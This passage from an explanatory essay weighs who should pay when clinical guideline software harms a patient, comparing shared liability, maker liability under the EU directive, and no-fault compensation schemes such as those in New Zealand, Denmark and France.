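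Doctors should answer for what the screen lets them check, which here includes whether the kidney result belongs to this patient and whether she has bled before. They shouldn't have to answer for whether the supplier loaded the latest edition.

Many people in British healthcare want liability to be shared. Gowling WLG reports that between 77 and 88 per cent of respondents in each group told the commission that the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. According to techUK, the commission favoured shared responsibility in its findings and warned against creating excessive fear among clinicians. A court might, for example, hold the hospital 60 per cent responsible and the maker 40 per cent. The objection is that working out the shares takes time and lawyers, and a hospital with little bargaining power may sign a contract that gives it nearly all the risk. The patient also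 loses out if she has to collect each share separately and one party is bankrupt. The EU directive avoids that problem by letting her claim the full amount from either party when both are liable under it.

If the maker pays for harm, the cost falls on the party that can correct every copy of the software and insure against mistakes. Makers object that they don't control a hospital's messy records or its delays in installing updates. They might also protect themselves with so many warnings that doctors stop reading them, or raise prices until only large companies remain in the market.

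No-fault compensation would pay the patient without first establishing who was to blame. New Zealand and the Nordic countries already have such schemes for treatment injuries, and the EU directive lets member states use compensation schemes when nobody can be held liable under it. Patients usually get their money sooner but often get less than a court might award, and they still have to show that treatment caused the injury. The main objection is that public money could cover harm caused by a company's carelessness.

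State bodies in Denmark, Iceland and France reduce that risk by paying claims and then recovering the money from manufacturers, according to the Legal 500. This seems the best model for guideline software, because the patient doesn't have to wait while seven organisations argue over what their logs show. The state body can use the decision records to recover the money from whoever failed, including the hospital or the ministry. Where no such scheme exists, a hospital can still require its supplier to carry insurance and to cover the costs that result if it fails to deliver a withdrawal notice.
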